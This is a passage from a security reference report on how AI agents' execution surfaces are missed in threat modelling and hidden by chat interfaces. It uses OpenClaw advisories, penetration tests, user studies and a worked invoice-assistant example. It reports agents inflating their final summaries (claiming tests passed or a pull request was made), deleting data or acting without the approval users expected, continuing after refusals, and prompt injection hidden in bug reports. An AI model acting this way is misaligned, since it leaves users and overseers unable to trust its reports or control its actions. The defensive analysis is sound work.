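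Ordinary use can produce similar failures. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) reconstructs a case reported on Reddit in which a user asks OpenClaw to debug a project, and the agent searches the configuration files, finds passwords and repeats them in its answer. The file tool and the model both work as intended, but nobody has decided whether the contents of those files may appear in a reply.

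Zhang and colleagues base their point on published research, from which we cannot tell what companies review internally. Many flaws also lie within a single component. Of the 470 OpenClaw advisories in Suwansathit and colleagues' study, 77 concern the part that decides whether a command may run, a security component that any review would be expected to cover. Akhond and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's problems to interactions between its parts, but the 521 weaknesses they labelled were concentrated in familiar categories such as access control and injection. A careful review of individual components would probably have found many of them.

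### Checks left to someone else

The most direct evidence about developers' reasoning comes from the two penetration tests, or authorised attacks, that IBM's researchers carried out in 2025. Afterwards, the researchers asked the development teams what security measures had been in place.

The bug-fixing assistant starts work when a developer tags a bug report on GitHub. Its team said users who add the tag are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The testers found, however, that an attacker could put instructions in a report that the agent would read but the developer wouldn't see, so the developer could not know what they were consenting to.

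The developers of the agent-building platform placed minimal restrictions on code because they assumed customers would add safeguards before using their agents in production. Eykholt and colleagues also report that developers relied on the security of their existing cloud systems, which had hosted other kinds of software. The monitoring on those systems didn't flag the malicious activity, because it came from a trusted internal service.

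The same thing can happen within one program, as it did with AutoGen Studio's missing login check for MCP connections.

Two products are a small sample, and the developers gave their explanations after testers had broken in, when it is tempting to say that the check was someone else's job. The bug-fixing assistant's team also clearly knew that its command tool was dangerous, because it had limited the tool to approved commands and banned some of their options. The team's reliance on the user's consent therefore explains why the protection was weak better than it explains why a team would leave a surface out of its threat model.

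Dividing responsibility for security can be reasonable. Cloud companies, for example, publish lists of which security tasks are theirs and which are the customer's. But an operator can make a check only if they know they are responsible for it and have the information they need. Eykholt and colleagues object that AI developers often rely on vague instructions to the model for security, or leave it to users who can't fully assess the risks.

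### Tools added after the review

A team might review an agent that can only search documents, and a few months later a developer connects it to email. Unless someone updates the threat model, it still describes the old agent. Leath and Huang call this threat model drift and consider it the main problem they encountered when several teams used their tool. New plugins, memory stores and system prompt changes can also make a threat model outdated.

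Teams may leave these surfaces out because of when they generally do threat modelling. In a survey of security practitioners at medium-sized and large software organisations, reported in Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025), 68% did threat modelling while gathering requirements, but fewer than half did it formally for every release. An agent's list of tools may not exist yet at the requirements stage. If the agent uses an MCP server that another company runs, the tools can change without a new release by the team.

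Repeating the work by hand would be laborious. Leath and Huang scanned one agent with five tools and found 24 assets, such as databases and stored passwords, and 169 data flows between them.

Both sources have an interest in the subject, since Security Compass sells threat modelling software and Leath and Huang were presenting their own tool. The survey covers software in general, so it does not show how often teams review agents. Drift also can't explain surfaces that were there from the start, such as the `eval` call behind the hotel search. A team that repeated the same review every month would probably have kept missing that call.

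### A diagram that ends at the reply

A shop's support agent might appear in a data-flow diagram like this:

```text
Customer -> Application -> Model -> Reply -> Customer
```

In STRIDE, the types of threat an analyst checks for depend on the kind of element in the diagram. In a common version, analysts check a process (a running program) for all six types, but check a person outside the system only for spoofing and repudiation. Because the last arrow takes the reply to a customer, the diagram gives the analyst little reason to ask whether the reply could change data or give somebody extra powers.

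If the team redraws the reply as input to an interpreter, the diagram becomes:

```text
Customer -> Application -> Model -> Parser

Parser -> Dispatcher -> Order search -> Database engine
Parser -> Dispatcher -> Memory file  -> Later prompts
Parser -> Web page   -> Customer's browser
```

The agent is the same, but the model's output now goes to several programs before it reaches a person. Each raises a question that the original diagram did not:

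| Where the output goes | What the team now has to ask |
|---|---|
| Parser | Could badly formed output run code or stall the service? |
| Database engine | Could a search return or change another customer's orders? |
| Memory file | Whose later conversations will include this note? |
| Customer's browser | Could the reply make the browser run a script or contact another server? |

The trust boundaries also change. The original diagram would probably have one between the customer and the application. The new diagram needs another directly after the model, where untrusted output enters the parser.

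Only one study comes close to testing this explanation on a real system. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three threat modelling methods designed for AI on a small or medium-sized company's software, which reads customers' emails and produces market reports. For each method, they compared the identified threats with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications.

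None of the three methods, AIaaS, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, identified a threat under "improper output handling" or "excessive agency", the two categories closest to this report's subject. They covered the model's inputs much better. All three included data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from or works with, and two included prompt injection. For the data leaving the model, AIaaS listed no threats, ADMIn covered only leaks, and ThreatFinderAI covered leaks and poisoning. None of them listed a threat involving how the next program would handle that data.

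However, the company's diagram did include the arrows leaving the AI components. The methods included no question about what the receiving programs would do with the data. This suggests that a badly drawn diagram is not the whole problem, and that redrawing it will help only if the analyst also asks what each receiving program can do.

The study covers a single system, and the researchers applied the methods themselves, leaving a category empty when the match was unclear. Seven of the company's developers then read a report of the results. When asked which threats were most valuable, they consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information. Because they were choosing from threats that the methods had already found, their answers don't necessarily show that developers think mostly about inputs and leaks.

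Incomplete diagrams are common among beginners. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) describes student teams whose diagrams gave only a high-level overview, without all the components and trust boundaries. A later class drew detailed diagrams, so people can learn to do this.

Many professional teams may not depend on diagrams. Shostack + Friends, a threat modelling consultancy, reports on a community survey in which 88% of respondents said their company used STRIDE, but only 37% of organisations named diagrams as a main source for identifying threats. If that is typical, where a diagram stops can't be the main reason most organisations leave these surfaces out.

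### OpenClaw's threat model and its advisories

OpenClaw publishes a threat model, and it also has more advisories than any other project in GitHub's database. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, counted 629 that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. One might conclude that the threat model failed to prevent hundreds of flaws, but the dates don't support this. The following timeline combines Suwansathit and colleagues' history with the date on OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), an early draft of the threat model:

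| Date | Event | Advisories so far |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Developers release the program as Clawdbot | |
| 31 January 2026 | The first wave of advisories begins | |
| 4 February 2026 | Last update to the early draft | |
| 16 February 2026 | The first wave ends | 73 |
| 28 February 2026 | The second wave ends | 223 |
| 15 April 2026 | The study's data end | 470 |

The developers may have started the draft before 4 February, since that date records only its last update. But the program had been public for more than two months by then, so much of the vulnerable code was probably older than the draft. Nor does a danger's appearance in the threat model show that the developers foresaw it, since they may have learned of it from an advisory. They have also revised the document since then, and the current version, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, is still labelled "draft" but marks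 one of its recommendations as implemented. A fair test would compare the date each flaw entered the code with the version of the threat model in force at the time, but none of these studies does this.

The current document weakens the explanation about diagrams, at least for OpenClaw. It places a trust boundary at tool execution and lists tool calls separately from replies to the user. But its table of data flows has no row for messages between agents. OpenClaw once stored these messages as if the user had typed them, so one compromised agent could give orders to another. The developers fixed this by recording where each message came from, so they know about the danger even though the table omits it.

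OpenClaw's flaws include plausible examples of all three kinds of failure. Its sandbox settings were probably an unrecognised surface. OpenClaw passed them unchecked to Docker, the software that creates the sandbox, so an agent that could change them could have given itself access to the host. The developers fixed this by writing a 208-line validation module from scratch, which suggests they had assumed that only a trusted person would choose the settings.

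The developers recognised the command filter as a surface but guarded it poorly. Between 22 and 24 February, they patched three ways around it. All three worked because the filter interpreted a command's text differently from the software that ran it. They have since improved the filter, but OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, the threat model's section on running commands and tools, rates the remaining risk as high.

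OpenClaw's developers recognise the risk of prompt injection and have partly accepted it. They write that attackers who adapt to a defence still succeed more than 80% of the time against the best defences available. Yet they don't treat prompt injection as a reportable vulnerability unless it also gets past another boundary, such as the sandbox. Similarly, they consider features that let a trusted operator run scripts in the agent's browser intentional when someone enables them, according to a copy of the project's security policy in the documentation for *moe-reference 1.3.5*, a separate software package.

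An accepted risk can still lead to a security advisory. OpenClaw had an option, documented as "less secure", that skipped a check on whether incoming requests came from Twilio, a phone and messaging service. Researchers later reported it as a flaw, and the developers removed the exception.

The total number of advisories is therefore a poor measure of how many surfaces OpenClaw's developers failed to recognise. Just over half of the 470 concern its gateway, which routes messages and checks who is connecting, or its links to messaging services. The threat model places both at its first trust boundary, so more of the advisories probably come from weak defences than from unrecognised surfaces. This conclusion is tentative because the developers may have drawn the boundary in response to early reports, and because many of these flaws concern who is allowed to give the agent orders and have little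 to do with model output.

When OpenClaw accepts a risk, it also leaves a decision to its users. For attacks that manipulate a tool's arguments, the threat model lists approval of dangerous commands as the current protection and describes the remaining risk as "High - relies on user judgment". Users need accurate information to make that judgment. The current diagram shows the Docker sandbox as the default, but Eykholt and colleagues found that in February 2026 the agent's main session ran outside the sandbox by default. The default may have changed since then, or the diagram may describe other sessions. To find out which commands can reach their own files, users would have to check the settings of their installed version.

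## How does a chat interface hide what is being run?

Someone who uses an agent through a chat window may never open its settings or logs. They judge what the agent did from the conversation, which can leave out most of the operations it ran.

Suppose a volunteer at a small charity asks an agent, "Why is our mailing list so long?" A minute later, the agent replies that the list contained 312 duplicates, that it has tidied them up, and that the list is ready for Thursday's newsletter. A log of the same request might contain five operations:

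| Operation in the log | What the volunteer sees |
|---|---|
| Read `members.csv` | A mention of the list |
| Write and run a Python script that compares email addresses | Nothing |
| Overwrite `members.csv`, removing 312 rows | "Tidied up" |
| Upload the new file to the newsletter service | "Ready for Thursday" |
| Save a memory note that the user wants duplicates removed | Nothing |

The reply sounds accurate, but some couples in the charity share an email address, and the script treated the second person in each of those couples as a duplicate. The agent has removed those people from the list and sent the result to another company. The volunteer asked a question and got an answer, so they have little reason to check whether any files changed. The saved note could lead the agent to do the same to the next list.

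### Several operations in one turn

The agent loop may run many times between a user's message and the reply, but a simple chat window shows only one exchange. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) points out that interpreting a request, picking an operation and carrying it out all look like "a single turn" to the user. The volunteer might have objected that they only wanted an explanation, or that two people can share an address, but the window didn't pause to let them say so.

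The agent also loses detail when it puts its results into words. *Software as Content* (2026) points out that chat is a stream of text, so tables and comparisons have to become sentences. Here, the agent described 312 deleted rows as "tidied up". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, argues that a chat bubble conveys a result, whereas people supervising an agent need to see the process. That includes which tools ran, with which inputs, and whether the user can undo the effects.

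Many agents show some of this through progress messages or tool calls that the user can expand, so how much a chat window hides depends on the product and on whether the user opens the details.

### A summary in place of the record

When a coding agent finishes, it usually writes a message describing its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares these messages with the tool-call logs from real programming sessions. The comparison is useful because the model writes the message, but the framework records the log.

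The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical message made four claims. Across 5,115 sessions, the messages referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions. When the researchers gave a language model only the messages and asked it to work out what kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running something, it recovered about a fifth of the log.

A summary should be shorter than a log, and few people would read a message that listed 59 actions. The 9.4% figure also counts every action equally, so omitting a routine file read counts as much as omitting a deletion. It shows how little of the process reaches the reader, but not whether the missing actions were dangerous.

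Some individual messages were more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files. Another reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge code into a project, when it had only inspected existing work. The researchers could not establish how often this happens. They used a language model to judge whether the logs supported such claims, but it agreed poorly with a person who checked 99 of them, and its errors usually favoured the agent.

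In the sessions studied, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final message tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. This could especially mislead careful users, who might compare the final message with the plan, find that they matched, and conclude that the agent had done what it proposed. Most of the sessions came from Claude Code, so the pattern may be different in other products.

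*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined 20,574 sessions for signs that developers objected to what an agent had done. Problems became less common overall, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. That doesn't necessarily mean inaccurate reports became more frequent. The method also misses any inaccurate report that the developer believed, because it relies on developers objecting.

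### Questions, commands and consent in one box

Conventional software usually separates viewing data from changing it. A mailing list program might have a search field and a delete button, so typing in the search field doesn't delete anyone. In a chat window, questions and commands go into the same box, and the model has to infer which one the user meant. "Why is our mailing list so long?" could be a request for an explanation or a complaint that someone should shorten it. One expectation users expressed in Yan's collection of incidents was that a question is not an instruction to act.

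Users may also give permission in the chat box without realising it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. In the Claude chatbot, they set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval" and asked for a draft. Claude created it without asking for approval, and the browser's log marked the call as needing none. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt.

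A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and the researchers could not inspect Claude's internal software. But they reproduced the result at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. The inference was reasonable in one sense, since they had asked for a draft and a draft isn't sent to anyone, but a user who chooses "Needs approval" would probably expect a separate question before the tool runs. The only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it, so no setting ensured that a user would be asked every time.

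### Written instructions and enforced limits

A user can type "don't delete anything without asking me", and the agent can reply that it understands. The framework adds the instruction to the prompt, but the model may not follow it. A rule in the dispatcher that refuses every delete call works regardless of what the model writes. The user can't easily tell from the conversation which kind of protection they have.

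Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

For *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan searched public problem reports about three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI, and reconstructed 30 episodes in which the agent's behaviour departed from what the user expected. In each case, Yan compared the limit the user had relied on with what the software enforced:

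| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | Safety rules in a subfolder loaded only when the agent used a particular file-reading tool |
| The user treated a written instruction as an enforced limit | 5 | An agent deleted thousands of current notes after the user asked to see a list first |
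| The user did not know about a capability | 5 | A sign-in email address appeared in the records of code changes |
| The user understood a control correctly, but it failed | 3 | An agent deleted a code branch despite an active rule against doing so |

In the subfolder case, the agent edited files with shell commands, so the safety rules never loaded. It corrupted a file, and the damage reached the backups before the user noticed. Stricter rules would not have helped, because the agent never read them. The user needed to know that the rules applied to one way of opening a file but not to shell commands.

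Hidden controls can also block work that a user has authorised. Some people gave Codex's desktop program full access and told it never to ask for approval, but it still refused deletions they had explicitly requested because a hidden setting for each task was overriding the visible one.

No user reported noticing a problem before the action began. Nine noticed during the action, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred. The zero is less surprising because Yan included only episodes with real consequences, which would usually exclude problems that users spotted in advance and prevented.

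The cases show that a working control can give a false sense of protection, and that experienced developers, who made up most of the group, can misjudge what it covers. They can't be used to estimate rates, because Yan chose well-documented cases, coded them alone, and included several that came from the same technical fault. The 17 cases of unclear controls and three of broken ones therefore don't show that unclear controls are nearly six times as common.

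### How practitioners judge what agents do

Yan's cases all involve something going wrong, while *Let the Agent Do It?* covers more ordinary use. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115. Almost half of the interviewees described having only a partial understanding, or none, of what agents do on their computers. One said they understood only the output and "observable things".

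Survey respondents were more confident, with 73.0% saying they fully understood what the agents did and 24.3% saying they partly did. Yet 62.6% expressed doubt about actions that agents claimed to be taking. Respondents may have been rating their understanding of the results they could see, which would explain both figures. People also tend to overrate their own understanding, and the survey did not test what respondents knew.

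Many of these practitioners check the agent's work rather than relying on the reply alone. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% checked its logs or its trace, a step-by-step record of its work. But these checks can miss things. Reviewing the charity's changed file would reveal the missing rows but not the upload. One interviewee could not tell what an agent's sub-agents, the helpers it starts for parts of a task, were doing or what instructions they had.

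Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set constraints beforehand and planned work with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing the results. People with less technical knowledge may find this harder. Both studies show that people depend on what they can see, but neither compared chat with another kind of interface, so they don't show how much of the problem is due to chat.

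### Approval requests and logs

An agent can help users see what it runs from a chat window by asking before it acts and keeping a log of what it did. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a program that draws an agent's operations as a branching diagram. In one example, a user saw three errors marked in red, opened them, and found that one came from a shell command with too many arguments. A plain final message might well have omitted that error.

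But people can miss an error even when they have a trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to supervise an agent that used a web browser. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two of them. A trace can contain both a record of an action and a model's description of it, and the two may look alike.

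The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A new group of 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The group was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the result still suggests that users' confidence is a poor way to judge a display.

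Approval requests can fail in a different way, by describing an action at the wrong level of detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a low-level argument. The volunteer would probably have agreed if the agent had asked whether to remove duplicates. To reveal the mistake, the request would have needed to mention that the script compared only email addresses.

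People also get tired of permission requests. Among the 107 survey respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. More than three-quarters paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but an execution surface that looks like a search would not get that extra attention.

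An agent can also keep working without making requests. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Codex eventually stopped making requests but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach complied with the earlier refusals.

Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents tended either to ask the user constantly or to let a model review actions in ways the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no such settings and used Gmail without asking. A user who had learned what to expect from one mode could easily have been wrong about the other.

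The 21 proposed systems variously aim to require little effort from users, define rules precisely, and enforce those rules with ordinary code instead of a model's judgment, but none fully does all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. The tests of commercial products date from mid-2026, and companies may have changed the products since.

### When people can see the action and approve it

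Clear permission requests might not be enough either. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and similar tasks. Seven of the 18 actions it attempted went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Each permission request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

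| How the system decided | Participants | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval requests per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant approved or refused every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The participant set rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. The share of unrequested actions these rules blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with individual approval, after statistical adjustment. It was also 14.5 points lower than with model review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

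Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Concealment can't explain those approvals, because each approval request had described the action.

Some participants may have wanted the extra help. In the group that approved every action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight, which seems harmless. But in the group with rules, participants approved 24 of 56 requests for unrequested actions that they had previously said the assistant should never take.

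Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control is a poor measure of protection. The experiment involved no real money or data, and Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules, although the original random sample gave a similar result. A team should therefore be cautious about treating an approval request, even a clearly worded one, as a strong safeguard.

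### Agents without a chat window

Agents that run in the background can hide their actions at least as well as agents in a chat. In one of the 30 episodes, a history feature woke a computer's display 42 times overnight. In another, a user limited a schedule to 17 runs and later counted 116 in the logs. Neither problem required a misleading reply, because nobody was in the conversation when the software acted.

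Removing the chat window would therefore not solve the problem, and a chat window that showed each command and its effects could be more informative than a silent scheduled task. The particular danger of chat may be that people feel less need to check what ran once they have a plausible account of the work. Without one, a user might check the log or might forget that the agent exists. None of these studies measured which happens more often.

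### Users and the teams that build the product

These studies give good reason to think that a chat interface can leave users with a false or incomplete picture of what an agent runs. The claim that chat also misleads the teams who threat-model the product rests largely on inference.

A development team has the source code, the tool registry and the server's logs, which users often lack. The chat interface could still affect the team's threat model if someone drew the data-flow diagram from a demonstration and ended it at the reply, as in the first diagram of the shop's support agent. This is plausible, but none of these researchers watched a team do it.

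The people in Yan's 30 episodes come closest, because most were experienced developers and some had read the agent's source code. But they were using somebody else's product and began investigating only after it surprised them. Michael and Roesner found that six of the 21 permission proposals had no stated threat model. Designers of security systems can evidently omit that step, but nothing links the omission to a chat interface.

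OpenClaw is a counterexample because its threat model separates tool calls from replies, even though people use OpenClaw through messaging services. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of analysts the same agent, with one group starting from the chat window and the other from a log of operations, and comparing the execution surfaces each group finds.

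## How can a team list its execution surfaces?

A team can build its list from the software that is running rather than rely on what a chat window shows. The process suits two or three people. They trace the model's output forward to every program that reads it, and trace sensitive operations backward to whatever can influence them. Then they test what they found and decide what to do about each surface.

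Nobody has tested the process as a whole. Some steps come from published work, and the rest were developed for this reference from the cases in earlier sections.

| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| Fix the version and the deployment | Published for source code, extended here to settings |
| Compare the running tool registry with the design | Synthesis |
| Trace each model output forward to every reader | Synthesis |
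| Search backward from sensitive operations | Published |
| List the local services the agent can reach | Synthesis, based on published advice about securing them |
| Record six facts about each surface | Mostly published, with interpreter and reversibility added |
| Confirm the behaviour in an isolated copy | Published, with harmless markers added |
| Remove, constrain, isolate or accept | Published defences, arranged here as four options |
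| Repeat after changes | Synthesis, based on published accounts of outdated threat models |

The methods for freezing the source code, searching backward, keeping a record and testing come mainly from Cui, who designed them to study 67 projects at once. A team reviewing one agent has to adapt them. The advice on local services comes from Microsoft's account of AutoJack.

### The invoice assistant

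Suppose a small wholesaler has built an invoice assistant on an open-source agent framework. Suppliers email invoices to a shared mailbox, and staff use a chat window to ask what is due or how much the company has spent. The assistant can also draw charts, schedule payments, keep notes about suppliers and export a spreadsheet for the accountant.

The design document lists five tools, one each for searching invoices, drawing charts, scheduling payments, saving notes and exporting spreadsheets. Its data-flow diagram shows invoices going in and answers coming out. Anyone who knows the mailbox address can send text to the model.

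### The version and the tool registry

Cui froze each project at a recorded commit, a saved state of its source code, so that every later finding referred to the same code. A team reviewing a live agent also needs to record its settings and surrounding software, because these affect what runs. The version matters too, because a reviewer who examined only the stable release of AutoGen Studio would have missed the route that AutoJack used. Microsoft warns that standard software inventories may miss Python packages installed with pip, the usual installer, and advises defenders to look for them in records of running processes and files.

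The wholesaler's team recorded the versions of the framework, installed packages and model server. It copied the settings files and the server's start-up options, and noted which folders, passwords and networks the assistant's user account could access.

The team then logged the complete tool definitions that the agent loop sent to the model. Reading the source code would have been less reliable because some frameworks register tools at runtime, which Cui lists as one reason source code analysis can be incomplete. The log contained six tools instead of five. The extra one, `download_file`, could save an email attachment to any location on the server. A developer had written it for a test, and the framework exposed every function in that module to the model.

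One export may not be enough. If administrators get more tools than other staff, or an MCP server connects only when someone needs it, the team has to export the registry in each of those situations.

### Forward from the model's output

One developer carried out the forward pass. For the chat reply and each argument of the six tools, the developer asked which program would read the text next, then which program would read the result, and so on. These programs included any that would read the text later, such as one that opens an exported file the next day.

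Zhang and colleagues list the parts of a local agent that handle data on its way to an action. This useful checklist covers the code that assembles prompts, parses output, dispatches tool calls, loads skills, saves memories, contacts the network and checks permissions. A company's agent may have other parts, such as a web page that displays the chat, so the developer added those.

The forward pass found eight surfaces. Four were in tools whose purpose made the danger fairly easy to suspect: the chart code, the payment call, the download helper and the search filter, which built a Python expression from a supplier's name. The other four were the parser on the model server, the chat renderer, the memory notes and the spreadsheet export. The export looked harmless until the developer traced the file to the accountant's computer. A spreadsheet program may treat a cell that begins with an equals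 sign as a formula, so a supplier could give a formula as its "company name" and have the program calculate it.

### Backward from sensitive operations

A second developer, who had not seen the first one's list, did the backward pass. This developer searched the assistant's own code and the framework for operations that run code, write files, query data, or open or accept network connections, then traced each one back through the code to see which values could influence it. Cui's categories also include controlling a browser or desktop, reading passwords and calling external tools, and a team whose agent does any of these should search for them too.

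The developer also used the operating system to list the programs on the server that were listening for connections. One was a debugging service that ran Python expressions for anyone who connected from the same machine. Somebody had switched it on during development and forgotten it. Microsoft's advice to require a login on local control interfaces also applies to debugging services like this one.

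The backward pass turned up six surfaces, four of which were already on the forward list. Together, the two lists contain ten:

| Surface | Forward | Backward | What interprets the output | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call parser | Yes | No | Parser on the model server | Malformed output runs code or stalls the server |
| Search filter | Yes | Yes | Python | A supplier's name becomes part of an expression |
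| Chart code | Yes | Yes | Python | Code reads or changes other files |
| Payment call | Yes | No | Payment provider | Money goes to the wrong account |
| Download helper | Yes | Yes | Operating system | An attachment overwrites a file on the server |
| Chat renderer | Yes | No | Staff member's browser | An image address carries invoice details to a stranger |
| Memory notes | Yes | No | The model, in later conversations | A false note influences a later payment |
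| Spreadsheet export | Yes | Yes | Accountant's spreadsheet program | A supplier's name acts as a formula |
| Plug-in loader | No | Yes | Python, when the assistant starts | A saved file runs as a plug-in |
| Local debug service | No | Yes | Python | Another program on the server runs commands |

The reasons for the omissions show where to look next. The backward search missed the parser, the renderer and the payment call because it did not cover the model server, the browser code or the payment provider's library. It did find the line that saves memory notes, but the developer took that line for ordinary logging and crossed it off.

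In the forward pass, the developer had crossed skill loading off the checklist because the assistant had no skills, but the framework's plug-in loader does much the same job under another name. The developer had also left out the debug service because no output was supposed to go there, although the chart code could have connected to it.

Combining the lists also revealed a danger neither developer had noticed alone. The download helper could save a file in the plug-in folder, and the plug-in loader would run it the next time the assistant started. The team should therefore check whether one surface can write something that another reads, even if each seems acceptable on its own.

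### Estimating how many surfaces are missing

The overlap between the lists shows roughly how many surfaces neither developer found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from wildlife research. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and let them go, then catch a second group and count how many have marks. If most of the second group are marked, they have probably caught most of the population.

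Here, the backward pass "recaptured" four surfaces from the forward list out of the six it found. That suggests the forward pass found about two-thirds of all the surfaces. It found eight, and eight is two-thirds of 12:

```text
estimated total = forward × backward / both
                = 8 × 6 / 4
                = 12
```

The team knows of ten, so the estimate suggests that about two remain. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same formula from a table with one unknown cell:

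| | On the backward list | Not on the backward list |
|---|---|---|
| On the forward list | 4 | 4 |
| Not on the forward list | 2 | Unknown, estimated at 2 |

The calculation assumes that the two passes are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a surface neither more nor less likely to be on the other. The backward list contains four of the eight surfaces on the forward list, so it should also contain half of the surfaces missing from the forward list. It contains two of those, so the unknown cell, for surfaces on neither list, should hold two more.

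Software engineers have used the idea for decades. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, Mills first applied it by planting artificial defects in a program and counting how many the testers found. But planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. Basin instead compared the real defects found by two testers, which is closer to what the wholesaler's team did. Eick and colleagues later applied the method to inspections, in which several people separately check a document for mistakes. They did not know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

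#### Small samples

Later tests with known defects were less encouraging. Briand and colleagues studied inspections of requirements documents by NASA software professionals and found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The estimates tended to be too low. The wholesaler's two passes correspond to two inspectors, which is below that minimum.

El Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of inspectors looking for 30 defects, running 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of inspector ability and defect difficulty. The best formula for two inspectors was Chapman's correction for small samples, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. For the invoice assistant it gives 9 × 7 / 5 − 1, or 11.6, which is close to the uncorrected estimate.

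Chapman's formula had a median error of zero when all the defects were easy to find and both inspectors were good. With the same inspectors, the median estimate was 53% too low when 20 of the 30 defects were hard to find. The estimate was low because both inspectors find the easy defects, so their lists overlap heavily and the search looks nearly complete. Execution surfaces probably vary at least as much in how easy they are to find, since a tool that runs Python is far easier to notice than a parser on another server.

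Twelve is also a very small population. *Evaluating the effect of the number of naturally occurring faults* (2009) reports that such estimates are generally too low but improve as the number of faults grows. By a common approximation, the 95% interval for the invoice assistant runs from 10 surfaces to about 32, so the team might have found every surface or missed about 22. The interval also assumes that the passes are independent and that every surface is equally easy to find.

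A single decision about whether two entries are the same surface can change the estimate considerably. The developer listed the export in the forward pass because of the formulas and in the backward pass because it writes a file. The team counted these as one surface. If it had counted them as two, the overlap would have been three and the estimate 16, and five surfaces would have seemed to be missing instead of two. With no overlap, the basic formula would divide by zero.

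#### Surfaces that neither pass can reach

A larger sample would not solve every problem. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) studied volunteers tidying a very large computer-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The volunteers wanted to delete parts that nothing else used, but text searches missed some uses, and one deletion broke the build. The researchers had a nearly complete index of uses from the compiled proof, so they could check a capture-recapture estimate against it.

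In a sample of 1,000 files, the estimate from a simple text search was 22% too high for uses that crossed from one file to another. About 18% of the search's matches were false, and a false match raises the estimate because it adds to one list without adding to the overlap. The true number, 74,660, was outside the 95% interval of 90,654 to 91,930, which was narrow because the sample was large. Likewise, if the wholesaler's backward list had included a seventh operation that the model could not influence, the estimate would have risen from 12 to 14.

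Surfaces that neither search could have found are a more serious problem for a threat model. Some uses in the proof existed only after the compiler had processed it, so a text search had no name to match. Takamatsu and colleagues point out that the overlap between two text searches gives no information about such items. For the invoice assistant, the equivalent might be a tool that an outside MCP server offers only at the end of the month, or a program at the accountant's office that automatically imports the spreadsheet and acts on it. Neither developer had access to those, so the estimate of two missing surfaces does not include them.

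The passes may not be independent either. If both developers learned about the system from the same diagram, they would probably miss the same surfaces, and the estimate would be too low. If the passes tend to find different kinds of surface, they overlap less and the estimate is too high. The wholesaler's team has some reason to expect both effects but cannot measure them.

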